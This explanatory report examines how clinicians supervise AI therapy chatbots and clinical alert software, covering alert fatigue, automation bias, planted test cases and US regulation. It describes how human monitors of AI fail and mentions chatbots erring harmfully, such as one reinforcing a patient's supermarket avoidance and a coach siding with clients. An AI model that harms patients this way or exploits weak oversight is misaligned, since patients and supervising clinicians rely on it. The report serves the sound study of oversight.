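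When a patient checked in, software estimated the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic data. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly chose one of two alerts. The interruptive version opened a window that the clinician had to act on or dismiss. The passive version showed "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over it.

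| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert | Year before, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not measured |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The interruptive alert clearly worked better than the passive one, which did no better than having no alert. Therapy services that rely on a coloured icon beside a patient's name may have the same problem. Even with the interruptive alert, clinicians decided to assess fewer than half of the patients. They chose to do an assessment in 121 visits, but the notes for 58 of those visits don't contain one. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording it.

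The software flagged 8% of 7,732 visits, and only about half of those alerts were interruptive, so the 71 clinicians each saw an average of about four pop-ups in six months. The trial shows that interruptive alerts work when they are rare, but not whether they would still work at four a day. Walsh and colleagues name alert fatigue as the main drawback of interruptive alerts, but report no measure of it or of the time clinicians spent.

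The results also show how clinicians could come to distrust the alerts. The patients' average estimated risk was a little over 3%, which would imply about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within a month. Their records showed no attempts and no new reports of suicidal thoughts. The hospital may not have heard of every attempt, but a clinician who followed up these patients would have seen almost nothing to confirm that the alerts were useful.

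### School software that scans students' writing

American schools have used software to look for self-harm in personal writing on a much larger scale. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that one company, Gaggle, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Its software scans what students write or search for on school devices and accounts at any hour. When it detects a possible problem, a Gaggle employee looks at a screenshot and decides whether to alert the school. If the danger seems imminent, the company phones school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

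Not all of its competitors have this human step. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 such companies. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having a human review team.

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, or about four a day. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). If Gaggle's staff followed their usual process, a person had already approved these alerts. A reviewer who sees only a screenshot may not know that a disturbing passage comes from an English assignment.

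In Vancouver, Washington, the school district's monitoring system flagged about 2,200 students, a tenth of its enrolment, within a year. One counsellor there received only three or four alerts a month and found them useful for catching suicidal thoughts and self-harm. So a system can produce many alerts in total without overloading each recipient. The district was paying about $328,000 for three years of monitoring, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that issuing more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if schools don't have enough counsellors.

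False alarms do more harm to students than to the staff who dismiss them. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle's software flagged a chat with friends in which she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

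True alerts can do harm too. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. In Vancouver, alerts potentially revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity. The district also accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a student stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

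Schools also describe students they were able to help. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a trafficking victim used the alerts to ask for help, knowing that a staff member read them. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that school staff and health workers told RAND researchers about students at imminent risk of suicide whom other school programmes would not have found.

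The companies' own estimates are less convincing. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in one year, but Education Week (2021) reports that this total included every flagged item with a clear suicide plan, whether or not the student would have acted on it. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes a district in Neosho that averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, a similar product, and had none in the next four years. A district that starts monitoring after unusually bad years will often see fewer deaths even if the monitoring has no effect.

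*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* provides better evidence by comparing 65 counties that used the product with 1,236 that did not. Suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon. Counties that bought the software may have done more for students in other ways, so the study can't show that the software prevented deaths.

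Students in Lawrence sued their district over the monitoring in 2025, and the case was still ongoing in September 2026. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for violating the state's open records law. Companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so records requests are one of the few ways to learn them.

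### How far this applies to therapy chatbots

The studies of Sona, Ash and Grow Therapy's coaching tool report no measure of alert fatigue among the clinicians who review alerts or transcripts. The 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined cover topics such as prescribing and sepsis. This evidence therefore does not show how quickly a chatbot's supervisors would tire, or how many true alerts they would then miss.

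The general pattern probably carries over to AI therapy tools, because clinicians have become less responsive to several different kinds of alert when there were too many or most were unhelpful. The numbers do not carry over, because working conditions can differ. A doctor who overrides a drug warning is usually busy prescribing and can dismiss it with a click. A therapist who gets an alert between sessions is in a similar position, but for a clinician on a central team, responding to alerts is the main job.

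That clinician also can't resolve an alert with one click, because it may take several calls. Fatigue might therefore show up as hurried calls or fewer attempts to call, which an override rate would not measure. Unanswered calls, which were common in the Sona study, could tire clinicians even when the alerts are true.

School monitoring is closer in content to AI therapy, since the software scans students' personal writing for signs of suicide risk. But it also scans essays and jokes, whereas people open a therapy tool to talk about their problems. So a larger share of a therapy tool's alerts might be real, if its detector is as good.

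### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to fix or remove alerts that help nobody. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide alert for hospital nurses that could fire because of a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list, even if the patient had been admitted for something else. The alert also included nothing the nurse could click to act on it.

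A service can also raise the threshold for an alert, as Grow Therapy did when its safety model kept flagging panic as a crisis. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a true case. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% at the lower threshold, and 85% and 99.5% at the higher one.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 95 | 85 |
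| False alerts | 1,998 | 500 |
| All alerts | 2,093 | 585 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 4.5% | 14.5% |

The higher threshold produces 1,508 fewer alerts, which saves 377 hours of work at 15 minutes per alert, but the software misses ten more people. The people it misses will often be those who hinted at suicide rather than stating it.

Fatigue can reverse the comparison. If clinicians respond properly to 95% of true alerts at the higher threshold, they help about 81 people. To help as many at the lower threshold, they must respond properly to 85% of true alerts while handling more than three times as many alerts in total. If they respond properly to a smaller share, the higher threshold helps more people. A service can see the hours it saves much more easily than the people it misses, and it can't choose sensibly between the thresholds without measuring how its clinicians respond.

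Tiers let a service keep the lower threshold but send only the most serious alerts for immediate attention. The less serious ones wait, and clinicians may never look at them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's tiered checks stopped 96.9% of flagged prescriptions in the mandatory tier, 54.2% in the warning tier and 1% in the reminder tier, which produced 52,146 alerts and stopped only 517 prescriptions. The tiers covered different kinds of error, so the alert tier alone doesn't explain the whole difference. A therapy service that puts alerts about vague wishes to be dead in its lowest tier needs to set aside time for someone to read them.

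Batching alerts lets a clinician review them together at a convenient time, which avoids the badly timed interruptions that hospital staff say they dismiss immediately. It suits missed exercises, slowly rising PHQ-9 scores and most questions about medication, but not disclosures of suicidal thoughts, because a patient who writes just after the daily review would wait almost 24 hours for the next one.

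Some hospitals require doctors to write a reason for overriding serious alerts, or use software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and stops sending them. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown that tiered alerts and both of these methods are feasible. Writing reasons takes time and can encourage copied notes. Software that learns from dismissals is riskier in a therapy service, because if tired clinicians began dismissing true alerts, it would stop sending them.

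A dedicated team spares therapists the interruptions, but its members see every false alert. An individual therapist may get alerts too rarely to tire of them, as in the earlier estimate for Grow Therapy.

The team lacks the therapist's knowledge of the patient. One patient might say "I can't do this any more" about work every Sunday night, while the same words from a patient who never complains would be a sharp change. The therapist would know the difference, but the team has to treat both messages as possible emergencies, which adds to the false alerts. A short note from the therapist on each patient's usual way of talking and past crises would help, if someone keeps it up to date.

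## Automation bias and failing attention in the reviewing clinician

Clinicians with alert fatigue may dismiss correct alerts, but they can also accept the software's mistakes because of automation bias. This is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a psychologist follows bad advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where the psychologist fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Clinicians can also miss problems without the software's influence, because their attention fades during a long run of good conversations.

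### Three ways to miss the same mistake

Suppose a chatbot has again helped the patient with panic attacks avoid supermarkets. If the scoring software rates the conversation as good, a clinician who takes only a quick look may accept the wrong rating. If the software doesn't flag the conversation, the clinician may skim it, assuming the software would have caught anything serious. Even without scoring software, a clinician who has already read 60 harmless conversations that day may no longer read closely enough to notice the problem.

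When an AI tool's output contains a false statement, the clinician at least has something to disagree with. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reports that software for drafting clinical notes described a patient's mood as euphoric when it wasn't. A clinician who was in the room can correct this from memory, but someone who reads only a summary of a chatbot conversation would have to check the transcript, and would first need a reason to. Omissions are harder to find because, as *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking, explains, the reader has to recognise what is absent.

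### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. People spent two hours watching a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of them after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed about 7% of tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

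*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* shows a similar difference among radiologists. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had detected 61% of a set of 379 cancers. When radiologists in a study read the same mammograms in a batch where half the women had cancer, they detected 81%. They also raised false alarms for 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% in ordinary screening, so they had become more willing to call something suspicious, not just more observant. AI support reduced false alarms to 14% but also reduced detection to 75%.

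No study seems to have measured this effect in clinicians who read therapy conversations, and text may differ from images, but the conditions are similar. If the tool erred in 5% of conversations, a clinician who read 72 a day would see three or four conversations with errors. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the clinician would see about one every three days, and would have less practice recognising errors and less reason to expect them.

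A better monitor can also make the reviewer less attentive. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who explained automation bias in terms of how people allocate attention. Someone who checks unflagged conversations for weeks and finds nothing will sensibly turn their attention elsewhere, and will be less prepared when the monitor misses something.

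Patients may still be better off with a more accurate tool, even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. If the tool erred in 5% of conversations and clinicians caught 80% of those errors, 1% of conversations would contain an uncaught error. If the error rate fell to 0.5% and clinicians caught only 50%, 0.25% would. The improvement becomes dangerous if the service still assumes that its clinicians catch 80% and relies on them to catch the rare errors that remain.

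### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop might be smaller in practice, because a tool in clinical use would be wrong much less often and the radiologists' answers in the experiment had no consequences for patients.

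Sánchez also reports a small study in which ten British radiology readers examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they typically found 71% without its help and 39% with it. This suggests that clinicians who check unflagged conversations could miss problems they would have noticed if the service had no monitor. They may also be unable to tell how often the monitor fails. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system before an outside evaluation showed that it missed two thirds of cases.

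Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered suggestions, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases had errors in their suggestions, the loss on those cases was presumably closer to 28 points.

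NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in a trial chose to consult ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not prevent automation bias, but it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis without it, because some cases lead doctors and software to the same error. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't, a difference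 that could be due to chance. Across all the consultations, the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI and 62.3% without it.

People may be misled as easily by other people as by AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Drafts for doctors and crisis counsellors

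Doctors increasingly start from an AI draft when they answer patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In trials at working clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, that correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply. A busy doctor therefore has reason to ignore the draft or to send it without checking it properly.

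Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified an average of 70% of their AI-drafted documentation. Those who trusted the software more checked less, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. The survey couldn't establish whether clinicians skipped only the passages that rarely go wrong.

The closest evidence from mental health work comes from a WhatsApp crisis line in India. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied counsellors who could request an AI draft during a chat, then edit, send or discard it. Over seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the software, and 29.5% were substantially edited versions of its drafts. The researchers say the other 70.5% had no substantial edits, but this figure seems to include drafts that counsellors rejected.

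Counsellors most often edited a draft by removing a question, sometimes to let the client lead the conversation. They removed expressions of empathy in a third of the edited messages. Several complained that the software suggested coping techniques too soon. But the drafts also included things they had missed. One counsellor had overlooked the absence of a client's husband and said the draft changed their whole view of the case.

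Pham and colleagues planted no errors and had nobody rate the unedited drafts, so a message sent unchanged could mean either a good draft or a careless check. Worryingly, 85% of the 20 people interviewed said cognitive overload prompted them to use the software, so they were asking for drafts when they had the least attention to spare for checking them.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes with a recommendation from software. The recommendations did not significantly improve the match between the clinicians' choices and those of experts.

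No published experiment appears to have asked mental health clinicians to review chatbot transcripts with and without an AI's verdict, or to look for rare errors planted by researchers. Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues rated transcripts without seeing AI scores, and almost a quarter of their ratings were "high potential for harm", so problems were not rare. Their disagreements show how difficult it would be to decide what counts as a miss. In 63 of 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "high potential for harm" and another chose "best practice" for the same part of a conversation.

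### When a reviewer justifies a riskier tool

If a tool errs in 1% of conversations and a clinician who reads them all catches 60% of the errors, 0.4% of conversations still contain an uncorrected error. The 60% is an assumption, but people do about as well in at least one other checking task. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 students found an average of 54% of the 12 errors that researchers had planted in AI-assisted writing, and the best group found 61%.

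Suppose the designers, knowing that a clinician will read every conversation, release a tool that errs in 3% of them. They might, for example, launch it before testing is complete or let it discuss riskier subjects.

| For every 10,000 conversations | Errors | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, no review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1% error rate, clinician reads all | 100 | 60 | 40 |
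| 3% error rate, clinician reads all | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 3% error rate, clinician reads one in ten | 300 | 18 | 282 |

More errors get through than if the service had released the safer tool without a reviewer. At a 60% catch rate, this happens whenever the reviewed tool's error rate is above 2.5%. The review may still look effective, because the clinician catches three times as many errors as before. Clinicians might catch a larger share once errors became more common, but they would need to catch 87% to bring uncaught errors back down to 40.

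The last row matters most for services that have grown. A company may justify launching a riskier tool by having clinicians read every conversation, then switch to a sample when there are too many to read. The original justification then no longer holds unless the company also reduces the tool's error rate.

### Judging first and giving reasons

Clinicians can record their own judgement before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. But deciding first doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected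 110 wrong answers but also gave up 23 right ones.

When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer changed their own in only 2 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it changed theirs in 15 of 23.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar test in pathology. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's estimate led them to move their own across an important threshold, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much it helps to make a judgment before seeing it.

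When clinicians rate a conversation before seeing the software's rating, the therapy service also has a record of their original judgment. It can then see how often clinicians change their ratings after seeing the software's, and a colleague can check whether the changes were improvements. But clinicians who read only flagged conversations already know the software flagged each one. A service could mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the labels, except for alerts that need an immediate response.

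Sánchez suggests that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the software's recommendation, but cites no trial of this. The results from Chanda and colleagues are a reason for caution. Persuasive sources misled the doctors in their study even though the doctors had to judge every source before giving a final answer, which is probably more demanding than writing a sentence of explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A useful written reason would therefore identify specific messages, for example those in which the chatbot took the client's side, so that a colleague could check them in a minute.

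### Planted cases, shorter shifts and second readers

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they miss. A therapy service could likewise add invented conversations containing known errors to the ones its clinicians review. There seems to be no direct evidence that this improves clinical review of chatbots, but it would let the service measure its clinicians' catch rate rather than assume it. A clinician who found 30 of 50 planted errors would have a catch rate of 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%.

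Planted cases also make errors less rare. If real errors occur in 1% of conversations and the service makes one conversation in 20 a planted case, the clinician will see about six times as many errors. The planted conversations would have to be convincing, because reviewers who learned to recognise them might read only those carefully. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians rated simulated users an average of only 2.9 out of 5 for realistic communication. The service would also have to keep planted suicidal messages from occupying someone a real patient needed.

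Mackworth's results suggest that reading in short blocks should help, but nobody seems to have tested this with therapy transcripts. The pathology study offers indirect evidence that working conditions matter. Time pressure did not make the experts more likely to abandon a correct judgement, but when they did, it was associated with larger errors in their estimates. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, agreement among the clinicians changed little over 90 conversations, from an alpha of 0.81 after the first 30 to 0.77 overall. The clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations, which may have kept their standards from drifting further.

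The evidence on second readers is better. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 of these readings, and the second reader found it in 20. In 13 of 316 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the first reader had correctly marked.

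If a second clinician did equally well with the 1% tool, they would catch about 15 of the 40 errors that the first clinician missed in 10,000 conversations, leaving 25. A second clinician who read independently and caught 60% of the 40 would leave only 16, but errors that one clinician misses are often hard for another to see. At five minutes per conversation, a second reading of all 10,000 would take 833 hours, so few services could do it for more than a small sample or the most serious cases.

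Second readers did better when they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist. They corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. They were also more likely to overturn a wrong reading by the AI than an equally wrong one by a colleague. So people don't always trust machines too much, and a service should tell clinicians which summaries and scores come from software. General warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could make mistakes reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been told.

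### What human review still catches

Defenders of human review can point to software errors that people corrected. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Physicians also corrected invented details in AMIE's notes, and reviewers at Grow Therapy noticed that the coach tended to side with clients.

Sánchez describes the strongest evidence that people and software can work well together, a Swedish screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. The automation bias found in experiments therefore doesn't always outweigh the benefits in practice.

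Therapy services can't assume they would get the same result. A radiologist can look at the spot the software marked, and later tests can show who was right. A clinician who sees a low score for a whole conversation has to work out what caused it, and may never learn whether the conversation harmed the patient. In a trial of complex diagnosis, where the AI's answers were also harder to check, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it must often have failed to benefit from its good answers.

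### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on software for long enough may become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasted.

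At the Indian crisis line, 69.6% of the counsellors surveyed thought the software had improved their skills, but no one tested how well they counselled without it. One worried about relying too much on the drafts and then having to take phone calls without them. Another refused to use the software because they wanted to learn the work themselves.

A clinician who reads flagged passages from chatbot conversations all day gets practice at judging replies, but little at noticing what a patient has left unsaid or deciding what to ask next, and could lose those skills. They would need them to recognise an omission in a transcript and to handle the phone call after an alert. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well clinicians work without AI. A therapy service could also have its reviewers read some whole transcripts without scores or summaries, and continue to treat some patients themselves.

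## What laws and professional bodies ask of the supervising clinician

Three American states passed laws on AI in therapy in 2025. Illinois and Nevada forbid clinician-supervised therapy chatbots, while Utah regulates the company that supplies the chatbot. None of the three laws specifies how a clinician should supervise one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked for advice but has not proposed a rule. Professional bodies hold clinicians responsible for care that involves AI, but mostly do not specify how much of the AI's output clinicians have to read.

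### Illinois and Nevada

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks such as billing and for "supplementary support" such as writing notes, but they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". If AI drafts a treatment plan or recommendation, the professional must review and approve it. If AI records or transcribes a session, the patient must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Professionals must not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy. Individuals and companies face fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

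Grow Therapy's coaching tool would seem to break the Act's rule on communication no matter how many transcripts its clinicians read. Holding each reply until a clinician approves it might not help, because the Act defines supplementary support as work that involves no therapeutic communication. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states even stops a therapist from using software to watch for suicidal thoughts. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, so a company might try calling its chatbot self-help, and would then need no clinician.

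The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation. Clinicians may not use AI in direct patient care. They may use it to organise session notes or billing records, but must independently check its output for accuracy. The licensing board can discipline clinicians who break these rules for unprofessional conduct.

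Nevada's rule on notes and Illinois's rule on treatment plans require a clinician to check every output. Both are manageable because the number of documents grows only with the clinician's caseload. A therapist with 25 sessions a week has at most 25 sets of notes to check, all from sessions the therapist took part in.

### Utah's legal defence for companies

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) allow mental health chatbots. The supplier must tell users that the chatbot isn't human and must not sell what they type, and can be fined up to $2,500 per violation. A supplier accused of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law can defend itself by showing that it filed a written policy with the state and followed it. Among other things, the policy must describe how the supplier:

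- involves licensed therapists in development and review
- tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy, which can be audits.

No individual clinician has to read a conversation, be on call or answer for the outcome. Having therapists read a random sample of conversations would meet the requirement for reviews. The real-time requirement is harder to meet this way. But the text doesn't demand a human response, so a chatbot that displays a crisis line might satisfy that requirement.

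The safety test could be the most demanding part. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 conversations and find no cases. They would also need to know how often human therapy causes the same harm, which few studies report.

Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that produce unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". A chatbot might therefore fall outside the law if a clinician approved every reply.

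Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 regulate companies and add no duties for clinicians. Assembly Bill 489 bars AI companies from implying that their AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. Senate Bill 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Professional guidance

Under the American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance on AI, psychologists should tell patients about the AI they use, obtain consent, evaluate its output critically and remain responsible for the final decision.

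*How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide from the publisher of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, advises clinicians to define what the tool is for, review its recommendations, set up a process for handling crises, document how its output influenced each decision, and audit its performance. The guide also warns of liability for negligent delegation, which broadly means handing work to a tool without adequate checks.

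That guide covers tools that advise clinicians, who can reject a suggested diagnosis before anyone acts on it. A therapy chatbot's reply usually reaches the patient before a clinician can review it. Neither document specifies how many conversations a clinician should read or sets a limit on caseload.

### The FDA's advisory meeting

Most mental health apps on the American market are consumer wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). In November 2025, the agency asked the committee about generative AI tools intended to diagnose or treat mental illness. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes the main test case, a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

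Committee members thought such a chatbot could shorten waits and reach more people. They wanted it evaluated in steps, beginning with clinician oversight, and wanted the evaluation to measure how often it missed safety events. They considered over-the-counter versions much riskier, especially one that diagnosed and treated people by itself. For children and adolescents, they wanted continuous clinician oversight even if the chatbot was prescribed.

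One questioner, Dr Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be accountable when they can't meet their responsibilities. The staffing requirement would address workload directly, but holding licence holders accountable could punish a reviewer for staffing levels that an employer chose.

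### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. An analysis by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), suggests formal policy could be several months or years away.

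The paper grades risk on two scales, one for the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output and one for how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive, and software may rank higher if patients use it themselves, since they can't easily check its answers. The agency would also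 consider how a conversation develops, so it would presumably judge the chatbot that helped a patient avoid supermarkets by the home delivery the chatbot eventually arranged, even if the first messages were harmless.

Once a device is on the market, the options include regular retesting, monitoring for changes in performance, and review of a sample of real inputs and outputs by independent clinicians. Grow Therapy's published reviews come from its own clinical team, so independent review would be a real change. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the supervising, and whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency would then rely heavily on the sample reviews, which would probably miss rare failures.

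The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals.

### A therapy agent on the market without authorisation

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Moen, whose company sells a mental health app, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found none (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, 2026). In December 2025, the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc that lets a language model talk to patients, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor (Steptoe, *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*).

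A generative therapy tool is nevertheless on sale with the FDA's knowledge. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes Unpacked, a voice agent made by Limbic. People with depression who are insured through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans, phone it for 20-minute CBT sessions. Unpacked is part of an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies sell a device before authorisation while they collect evidence on how it performs.

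Licensed clinicians employed by Limbic's care provider supervise every patient. They review sessions and outcomes, receive safety alerts during calls, and can adjust or take over treatment. People with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders are not eligible. Innolitics doesn't report how many patients each clinician supervises or what share of sessions the clinicians review.

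Innolitics would place Unpacked in the FDA's category of supervised action with limited consequences. Without the clinicians, Unpacked would move to the autonomous category, where the agency might expect stronger evidence. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe their tools as supervised, which gives the FDA reason to ask how much supervision takes place.

The alerts alone can't provide all of that supervision. In Limbic's tests on 2,626 messages, its risk detector scored 0.69 out of 1 on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If those two values were equal, the detector would miss 31% of risky messages, and 31% of its alerts would be false.

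### The European Union's AI Act

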